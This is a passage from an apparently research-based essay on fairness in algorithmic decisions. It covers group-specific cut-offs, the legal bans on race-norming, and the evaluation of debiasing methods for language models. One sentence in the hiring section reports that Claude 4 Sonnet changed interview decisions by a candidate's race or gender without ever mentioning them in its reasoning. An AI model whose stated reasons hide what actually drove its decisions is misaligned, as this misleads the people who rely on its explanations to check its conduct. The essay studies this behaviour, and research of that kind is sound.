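The employer hires 20 more qualified people and 15 more unqualified ones. The share of group B hires who are qualified falls from 86% to 76%. The change still benefits the employer if a bad hire costs less than 1.33 times what a good hire is worth. But if the employer has only the original 160 jobs to fill, it must also raise group A's cut-off, and it will reject some qualified people in group A whom it would otherwise have hired.

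Unqualified applicants now have a better chance in group B than in group A. A stricter goal, equalised odds, requires equal acceptance rates among unqualified applicants too. A fixed cut-off for each group usually can't equalise both rates, so Hardt and colleagues add a lottery. In the example, the employer could pick 3 in every 14 applicants from group A at random, ignore their scores, and accept each with a probability of 80%. Group A's acceptance rates would then be 80% for qualified applicants and 25% for unqualified ones, the same as group B's.

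This achieves equality by making worse decisions about group A. The employer accepts 15 additional unqualified people from that group and no additional qualified ones. It would also have to tell some rejected applicants that they had lost a lottery, which few employers would want to defend.

### What equal treatment cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues estimated these costs with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. Their imaginary lender breaks even when 82% of its borrowers don't default. With one cut-off score for everybody, among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people.

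The lender earns most if it sets each racial group's cut-off purely for profit. The other rules earn these shares of that maximum:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds costs the lender much more than equal opportunity because the lender must judge every group only as accurately as it judges the group whose behaviour the score predicts worst.

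Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender pay for poor predictions, because the lender, unlike rejected applicants, can invest in better ones. That is a good argument, though people who get loans they can't repay suffer too.

Hardt and colleagues also limit their claims about what equal rates prove. They describe two imaginary worlds with identical statistics. In one, the score uses race or a close substitute for it. In the other, it uses only income, which differs by race and determines who repays. No test that uses only the scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish the two. They therefore offer their measure as a way to find possible unfairness, and recommend the correction only when better data is no longer an option.

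### When the correction comes too late

The correction works well if the score is good. Hardt and colleagues proved that when a score is the best possible estimate of each person's chance of being qualified, group-specific cut-offs (with a lottery if necessary) give decisions as good as any fair method could. With a worse score, the extra expected loss is at most 2√2 × *d*, on a scale where the loss from a wrong decision is at most 1. Here *d* is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of people whom the actual score and the ideal score place above it, measured separately for qualified and unqualified people in each group. If *d* is 0.01, the extra loss is at most about 0.028.

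Within months Srebro, one of the method's inventors, helped show how badly it can fail. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) describes a population in which half the people are qualified. In one version of the example, a person's group matches their qualification 95% of the time, and a test result matches it 90% of the time. The errors in the two are unrelated.

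A model trained only to make as few mistakes as possible will ignore the test result and go by group alone, because group is more often right when the two disagree. It accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A program that sees only the model's decision and the person's group cannot recover the test result. It can treat the groups equally only by deciding without any useful information, so it is wrong half the time. A model required during training to treat the groups equally would use the test result and be wrong only 10% of the time.

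The correction fails here because the test result can't be recovered from the model's yes or no. If the model instead reported the probability that each person was qualified, cut-offs of 0.8 for the favoured group and 0.2 for the other would reproduce the test result exactly. But Woodworth and colleagues also found cases where probabilities don't help. For instance, a model limited to a few features can end up using group membership and not the test result.

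They concluded that developers have to account for fairness during training. Their own procedure still includes a correction afterwards to reduce any remaining discrimination. They also showed that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier during training is computationally intractable in general, so developers who follow their advice must use an approximation.

### A comparison of 11,000 models

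Such counterexamples might be rare in practice. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for them in real data by training about 11,000 models on six datasets. Five of these came from an American census survey, with tasks such as predicting a person's income or employment. They used 20 training methods, some ordinary and some designed to equalise error rates between groups. Most of the tests compared four racial groups.

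Earlier comparisons were often uneven, because a fairness method could look better if its underlying scores were more accurate or if it left a larger gap between groups than the correction it was compared with. Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first problem through what they call unprocessing. For each model, including those trained to be fair, they chose the group cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy, regardless of fairness. This showed how good the model's scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and chose new cut-offs for every permitted gap between groups, starting from zero.

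That single model, with different cut-offs, matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness. The correction also took little computation, while one of the training methods took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

Hardt helped to invent the method that won, but the study is large and its code is public. More importantly, on three of the five census datasets, the model with the best scores came from a fairness method. In these cases the benefit came from more accurate scores, which cut-offs could then turn into fair decisions, so the study doesn't show that changing the training is useless. The data was also all in tables, where standard methods probably come close to the best possible score. Cruz and Hardt left text and images for later work.

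Later theoretical work partly supports them. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) cites a proof that correcting outputs does as well as training for fairness if the original model is multicalibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities are right on average within many overlapping subgroups. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed one method that corrects outputs and one that trains for fairness, both for decisions with more than two possible answers. They proved that both methods approach the best possible balance of accuracy and fairness as the data grows and the estimates improve. Combining the two generally gave results between those of each method alone.

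*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, still describes training-time methods as typically giving the best trade-off. Cruz and Hardt's experiments are a good reason to doubt that for tabular data.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model can make the same kind of decision if a developer asks it a question with a fixed set of answers. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), a study from Google DeepMind, had the company's PaLM 2 model decide whether online comments were toxic. The model flagged harmless comments as toxic 89% more often when they mentioned Muslims, and 48% more often when they mentioned Jews, than when they mentioned Christians. When the prompt told the model to be as fair as possible, both rates were still about 40% higher than the rate for Christians.

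The researchers then trained a small second model and added its scores to PaLM 2's. This reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy, and didn't require identifying which group a new comment mentioned. But when they trained a classifier on the language model's internal activity, building fairness into that training generally worked better than correcting the scores afterwards. The results for tables therefore don't fully apply to text.

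In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) applied a similar idea to GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not release. They asked the model two kinds of question about each person, for example what occupation a biography described and whether its subject was a man or a woman. They then trained a small classifier using only the probabilities of the possible answers. On five datasets, two of them text, this generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than leaving the predictions uncorrected.

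The small classifier needs few examples, but it soon stops improving as more are added. On one income dataset with open models, it did best with fewer than 1,000 training examples, while classifiers that could use the models' internal activity did better with many more. Leaving out the question about the person's group usually made the results worse. So the correction works partly because the language model can infer sex or race, information that some methods for changing models try to erase.

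All this assumes that the model's scores have a stable meaning. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen job applicants, casts doubt on that. All four models picked the stronger of two CVs significantly more often when it came second. Two of them picked the weaker CV more than half the time when the stronger one came first. Changing the cut-off cannot correct a comparison that depends on the order of the CVs. The audit also compared two other ways of asking, and found that a model could change a CV's score without changing its shortlisting decision. It recommends that employers calibrate the model separately for each job, which is sensible but removes much of the convenience of a general model.

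### Why the method doesn't carry over to open-ended text

Using a separate cut-off for each group requires a fixed decision, a reliable record of the right answers, and a way to know or predict which group each case belongs to. Even hiring meets these conditions imperfectly, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. If prejudiced managers wrote the performance reviews, the record of who was "qualified" is also biased.

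| Condition | Loan application | Comment filter | Chatbot's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decision | Approve or refuse | Allow or block | None |
| Right answer | Repayment, for people with credit | Readers' judgments, often disputed | Usually no agreed answer |
| Group | Known if the lender records it | Often mentioned in the text | Often unknown |

The middle column matters because a bias filter is itself a classifier. A company that can't equalise what its chatbot writes may still be able to equalise the filter's mistakes, so that the filter blocks harmless text about Muslims no more often than harmless text about Christians.

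Group-specific correction can even equalise some features of free text. In the invented reference letters, 63.2% of men's letters and 25% of women's used the word "brilliant" after the filter had removed the insults. A program that knew each candidate's sex could keep every letter that called a woman brilliant, discard about 81% of those that called her hard-working, and have the model replace each discarded letter until one passed. "Brilliant" would then appear equally often in men's and women's letters, without any change to the model's weights.

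This works only because the example is simple. The records are identical, so nobody has to decide who deserves the word, and every letter falls into one of two types. ChatGPT's letters about Kelly and Joseph differed in many words, so balancing one word would have left the other differences in place. If the candidates' records differed, the program would also need a list of which letters should include "brilliant", and no employer has one.

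Google's answers about being alone with an Algerian or an Italian are harder still. The closest thing to a right answer is whether the woman was actually in danger, which Google never finds out. The group in question is also the man's, and he isn't using the service.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that nobody can make a general-purpose language model satisfy such conditions across all its uses. A lender can calculate error rates for its own applicants, but a chatbot has no definite population, and each of its tasks may call for equality between different groups, measured differently. The paper accepts that a language model can work as a narrow classifier, but most people don't use one that way.

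Anthis and colleagues' argument does not support correcting the model instead of its outputs, because they doubt that any current technique can adjust a model's weights finely enough to suit every use. A lender may want to remove information about gender, but a doctor needs it, and so does someone writing an email about a conflict between a man and a woman.

### The legal limit on separate cut-offs

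American law often forbids this method where it works best. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began ranking people who took its tests only against others in their own ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) reports that the agency did so without public debate and that the practice had become highly controversial by the mid-1980s. Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

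The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011) makes it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores" on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If groups A and B were men and women, or two races, an employer that lowered B's cut-off on such a test would break this rule. The next paragraph of the statute, with some exceptions, forbids any employment practice in which race or sex was a motivating factor, so arguing that a language model's rating of a CV isn't a test probably wouldn't help an employer much.

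The credit example has the same problem. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) concludes that separate credit thresholds by race would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, even though they roughly equalise outcomes. Public agencies also face a constitutional limit. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that American courts treat government decisions based explicitly on race or gender as suspect and examine them more strictly.

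Moving the correction into the model may not avoid the legal problem. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) compared neural networks trained to be fair with a system that openly infers each person's group and adjusts the cut-off to match. It found that the networks behaved the same way, and argued that the law should therefore treat both alike, even if nobody gave the networks the person's race or sex. This is the researchers' argument, not a court ruling. If judges accept it, a company that retrains its model to produce the same decisions will be no safer than one that sets two cut-offs. An employer can still look for a test that predicts group B's performance more accurately and apply one cut-off to everybody. Hardt and colleagues recommend trying better data of this kind first.

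## Whether changing the model works better

Critics who reject filters need to offer something better, especially for open-ended text, where no employer or lender can adjust a cut-off. It seems fair to judge the alternatives as strictly as critics judge filters. A good remedy should reduce bias in situations its developers did not tune it for, without making the model much less capable.

### Prompts

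Prompting is the easiest alternative, although it also leaves the weights unchanged. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested how much prompts help in *Bias after Prompting*. They gave four models 3,160 sentences, each containing two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". The bias score is the average size of this difference, so 0% is ideal.

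The researchers measured the difference between the probabilities a model gave to the two occupations as the next words, first without asking it a question and then with a multiple-choice question. The two sets of differences correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model, so a model still associated the same occupations with men when asked the question. But a correlation stays the same if every difference shrinks by half, so it is a poor measure of how much bias remains. Llama 3 70B's bias score fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers asked the question, even though the correlation was 0.94.

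They also tried prompts designed to reduce bias. Llama 3 8B scored 27.8% with an ordinary question, 25.8% when told to avoid bias, and 29.0% when asked to explain possible stereotypes before answering. Two other prompts worked much better. One had the model reason with neutral placeholders before it saw the original words, which lowered the score to 5.7%. The other began with a reversed stereotype, such as "most flutists are men, and most drummers are women", and lowered it to 9.3%. The remaining bias then tended to run against the usual stereotypes.

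Neither prompt worked reliably on the other models. With the placeholders, the correlation between a model's original bias and its prompted bias stayed at 0.88 or higher in all three. With a stronger version of the reversed stereotype, which used "all" in place of "most", the correlation was still 0.87 in Falcon 40B but fell to −0.80 in Llama 3 70B, whose bias had largely reversed. A company that relies on such a prompt would have to test it on every model it uses, and again after each update.

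### Steering and concept erasure

Steering and concept erasure act inside the model while it runs. Both rely on the finding that a concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's activity, much as gender did in the word vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues corrected. A typical procedure has three steps:

1. The developer runs the model on two sets of texts that differ in the concept, such as applications with men's and women's names, and records its activity.
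2. A program averages the activity for each set and subtracts one average from the other, which gives the direction.
3. When the model processes a new text, the program changes its activity along that direction.

Erasure removes the difference between the two groups, while steering shifts the activity towards one of them. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) explains when each makes sense. Erasing gender may help if gender is irrelevant to the task. Erasing toxicity could backfire, because a model that can't distinguish toxic text from harmless text might write more toxic text, so a developer would want to steer towards harmless text instead.

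Both methods change the model's activity, not its stored weights, so the old behaviour returns when someone runs the model without the extra program.

Erasure can also be incomplete. The standard version makes the two groups' average activity equal, which prevents any linear classifier from recovering the concept. A non-linear classifier may still recover it, for instance from a difference in how widely each group's values are spread around the average. Singh and colleagues derived a steering method that matches the spread as well, and proved that it reduces, on average, the kind of gender clustering that Gonen and Goldberg found in corrected word vectors.

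*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a small classifier to detect when the model is about to give a stereotyped answer. Only if the classifier puts the probability of this above 50% does the program steer the model, by adding a direction to the activity in one middle layer. The researchers computed this direction from 110 pairs of prompts. In one pair, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have a meeting, and the question is who forgot it. One prompt ends by choosing the older person, and the other ends by choosing "not enough information".

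Steering raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 71.0% to 90.2% on BBQ, a large set of questions about stereotypes. That result probably overstates how well steering works, because the researchers had also used BBQ questions to train the classifier and find the direction. Better evidence comes from UnQover, a separate set of similar questions, where accuracy rose from 20.8% to 58.0%. The effect on free text varied by model. GPT-4's bias rating of Llama 3's continuations barely changed, from 19.4 to 19.2 out of 100, while its rating of Vicuna 13B's fell from 20.3 to 14.2.

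A large fall in a bias score can also include a loss of useful information. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, had eight models name the gender indicated in a sentence, and measured the difference between the probabilities of a female and a male answer. Subtracting the gender direction lowered the typical difference from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral Nemo 12B, and from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo 2 7B. But many of the sentences stated the person's gender. For those, a difference near zero means the model can no longer report that gender, which would be a serious fault in a model used for translation or medical assistance.

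### Hiring decisions with realistic details

The best evidence for changing a model's activity comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from information technology workers and changed only the names, so that each CV appeared to come from a Black or white man or woman. The models decided whether to invite each person to an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

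The warnings worked when the prompt contained little other information, and the four open models showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking these commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

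Whenever a clear bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 points. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused this, but removing it made little difference. Developers may have overcorrected during post-training, though Karvonen and Marks did not test that.

The models' written reasons did not reveal this. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning.

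Karvonen and Marks then edited the activity of the open models. They found directions for race and gender from short invented scenarios, not from the CVs. For each direction *u*, they calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. At every word and every layer, the program moved the activity *v* to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose that texts with white names average 5 along the race direction and texts with Black names average 3. The midpoint is 4, so the program moves CVs at 5.2 and 2.9 both to 4. Plain erasure would move both to 0, a value that may never occur in the model's normal use. In early trials, plain erasure left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, although two other models could still give them.

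The edit kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every condition, and usually below 1. It also worked when the researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse. This is strong evidence that the method carries over to new situations, since the data used to make the edit included no real CVs or college affiliations.

The edit usually had little effect on the models' other behavior. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. In conditions where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. But the study covered only two races and two genders, and its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. An employer that rents a commercial model can't make the edit itself.

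### When editing a model's activity makes it fail

Another 2025 experiment went much worse. In *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, Xia (2025) computed a direction from 500 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped prompts and added it to the activity in layer 16 of an instruction-tuned model. The model failed at all four strengths tested, and 97% of its outputs were invalid. Xia attributes this to a conflict with the model's safety training and concludes that such edits are unstable in general.

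That conclusion is too broad, because FairSteer also added a direction to a middle layer of an instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, and the model became more accurate. Xia tried only one layer and steered every input, whereas FairSteer chose its layer by testing and intervened only when the classifier detected bias. Still, the failure and the early trials on Gemma 3 together give good reason not to assume that an edit will be safe just because a similar one worked on another model.

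Xia proposes leaving the model's internal activity alone and correcting the scores from which it computes next-word probabilities. The method runs the model twice, once with the part of the prompt that evokes a stereotype and once without it. It then lowers the scores of words that the stereotype made more likely, especially words related to it in meaning. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B's share of stereotyped choices fell from 61.5% to 23.4%, while its share of irrelevant answers rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. The paper reports reductions of 62–70% on all its datasets, but its own table shows a reduction of only 23% on BBQ, from 72.4% to 55.6%. The method also requires someone to identify the part of the prompt to remove, which is hard when the only cue is a candidate's name.

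Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, also intervene just before the output. They identify the values in the model's final activity that contribute most to stereotyped guesses and set them to a constant. They report less bias in three models, with little loss of ability.

### Changing the weights

Other methods change the model's weights. Xu and colleagues compared four of them with four kinds of prompt in BiasFreeBench, a set of tests for methods that reduce bias. For one of the four weight-changing methods, preference training, they trained models to prefer one continuation of a sentence to another. After "The physicist was getting ready to go to work", the preferred continuation was about a young woman with perfect vision, and the other was about an older white man with glasses.

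Another method, called Task Vector, edits the weights. The developer trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, calculates how much each weight changed, and subtracts that change from the original weight. If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53 in the biased copy, it becomes 0.47 in the corrected model.

The table shows the percentage of bias-free answers for two of the seven models. The single questions come from BBQ and the conversations from FairMT, which Cheng and colleagues had also used to test BiasFilter.

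| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, questions | Llama 3.1 8B, conversations | Qwen2.5 7B, questions | Qwen2.5 7B, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.4 | 76.8 | 44.3 | 58.8 |
| Prompt to reason step by step and avoid bias | 82.8 | 94.4 | 87.2 | 95.2 |
| Preference training | 58.6 | 82.5 | 43.4 | 59.6 |
| Task Vector | 82.8 | 80.6 | 64.6 | 63.8 |

Prompting generally works better than training. When Xu and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, prompts also worked better on the larger models, while the results of training stayed about the same across sizes. A company that has to choose quickly therefore has a strong reason to write a better prompt.

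The comparison somewhat favours prompts, though. The prompts instructed the model to watch for bias in the question it was answering, while the preference training used sentence continuations and had to carry over to questions and conversations. Hesitant models also scored higher on the single questions, none of which had a definite answer. A safety-training method that made models more decisive lowered Mistral 7B's score on these questions from 81.2% to 47.3%. On the pronoun sentences that Sivakumar and colleagues used, asking Llama 3 8B to reconsider its answer made it slightly more biased.

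Task Vector did well on bias but made the models worse at other tasks. On COPA, a test that asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects, Llama 3.1 fell from 94% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about short texts fell by 22.6 points. Preference training changed the results on these tests by no more than 2 points. Task Vector changed the answers to the single questions most but also did the most harm, and some of its apparent fairness may come from the model being worse at choosing any answer.

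Preference training on examples about gender alone worked about as well as training on every kind of bias in the data, which suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of forbidden answers. Xu and colleagues caution that the gender examples may have been better, or may have touched on other kinds of bias. On the single questions, the method left Qwen2.5 slightly worse than before.

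### Training a model to correct its own reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, a stereotype in its first sentence can influence everything after it. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed this by starting models' reasoning with a biased thought, such as that a chief executive must be dominant and so the male candidate is suitable. The models wrote "Wait" or "But" in 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, and even then they usually went on to justify the stereotype.

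Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to change course at that point. Each training example has a sound and a stereotyped continuation of the same reasoning. The program scores each continuation with the kind of log ratio BiasFilter uses, here comparing the model in training with a fixed earlier version. The margin is the sound continuation's score minus the stereotyped one's. If training doubles the probability of the sound continuation and halves that of the stereotyped one, the margin is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39, before scaling. Training raises this margin without penalising the acceptable reasoning that came before the stereotype.

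A model could raise the average margin by improving only on easy examples. To discourage this, the researchers added a measure of how evenly the margins *r* are distributed over a batch of *B* examples:

J = (Σr)² / (B × Σr²)

Four margins of 1 give a value of 1. One margin of 4 and three of 0 have the same total but give 0.25. In a final stage, the model generated its own corrections to unlabelled questions, and the program kept those whose conclusions stayed the same over several revisions.

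On 1,000 BBQ questions, the number of wrong answers fell from 89 before the training to 26 afterwards. The share of wrong answers that relied on a stereotype fell only from 29.2% to 23.1%, but because there were fewer wrong answers overall, the number of stereotyped ones fell from about 26 to about 6. Stereotypes still appeared in 8.0% of reasoning steps, down from 9.3%, so the training seems to have made the model much less likely to base an answer on a stereotype, but only slightly less likely to include stereotypes in its reasoning.

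The model was trained on BBQ questions, so its results on other bias tests matter more. Scores rose on four of the five other tests, with the largest gain on one about credit, from 52.2 to 65.8, and slipped on the fifth from 72.4 to 72.1. The model's ability did not suffer, as accuracy rose from 87.2% to 87.6% on school mathematics problems and from 83.7% to 93.1% on multiple-choice science questions. The science gain is too large to come from removing prejudice. The training included explanations written by GPT-4o, which probably taught the model to handle multiple-choice questions better in general, and some of the gain in fairness may come from this too.

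Feng and colleagues also report that their method beats BiasFilter, but their comparison is not very informative. They applied BiasFilter to the model they had already trained with their method, where it lowered the average score from 81.7 to 78.6. The filter made that model worse, but the test doesn't show which method would help an uncorrected model more. It is also unclear exactly what they tested, because they describe BiasFilter as a keyword filter, although Cheng and colleagues built it around a reward model.

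### Choosing the training text

Yahia and colleagues found that bias appears early, so they want developers to intervene in pre-training. The obvious way is to remove offensive text, but *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that developers may then have to choose between a model that writes less toxic text and one that recognises toxic text better. Later fine-tuning reduced the effects of this choice but did not eliminate them.

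In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo with 1 billion parameters on the same clean web text, adding increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They reasoned that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with an unrelated concept, shifting the model's activity by 1 along the toxicity direction also shifts it by 0.8 along the other. In a tiny model, the researchers found that a rare pattern overlapped less with others when it appeared more often in training. Training on more toxic text might therefore make the toxicity direction more distinct, so that a developer could reduce toxicity with fewer side effects.

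The prompts used to test the models included hostile text about 13 groups, among them ethnic minorities and disabled people. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean text. With any of the three corrections, it was less toxic than the clean model. Stronger steering lowered its toxicity score to 8.2 but raised its average penalty per token on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 2.85. At a similar penalty of 2.88, steering had lowered the clean model's toxicity score only to 19.8. The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data and shrank when the researchers added more.

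These were very small models, and the toxicity scores came from Perspective. The result also does not show that biased text about jobs or nationalities would have the same effect. But it is evidence against the simple view that the best way to reduce bias is to keep prejudice out of the training text. A model trained on text that includes prejudice does need the later correction, because it is worse before that step.

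### Whether a correction survives further training

A correction early in training is more useful if it lasts when other companies adapt the model. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that such corrections often don't last. They removed bias from RoBERTa's representations of words, then fine-tuned the model to identify occupations from biographies. The correction worked on RoBERTa itself but barely changed the finished classifier, which was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly when the biography used "he" rather than "she".

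Replacing RoBERTa's weights with random numbers before fine-tuning removed everything it had learned in pre-training. The pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions. Most of the bias must therefore have come from the biographies. In a statistical analysis, a 10% rise in the share of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in women's success rate relative to men's. Reducing RoBERTa's own bias by as much as the correction had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

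When Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same. Orgad and colleagues got a much larger improvement from balancing, but their biographies still contained names and pronouns, which Steed and colleagues had removed. The remaining bias probably came from subtler differences in how the biographies describe women and men, which balancing the numbers doesn't change.

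*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one task with a method that reduces bias, then gave it a new final layer and fine-tuned it on another task with no further correction. They reported that the finished model was less biased. So a correction made through training may last better than one that only edits the representations of words.

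Both studies used older models that companies fine-tune for a single task, while many companies now adapt a model only by writing prompts. Sivakumar and colleagues found that a model's original pattern of bias usually persisted when it was adapted this way. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records should therefore look for bias in those records first, while one that only writes prompts depends much more on what the model's developer did before releasing it.
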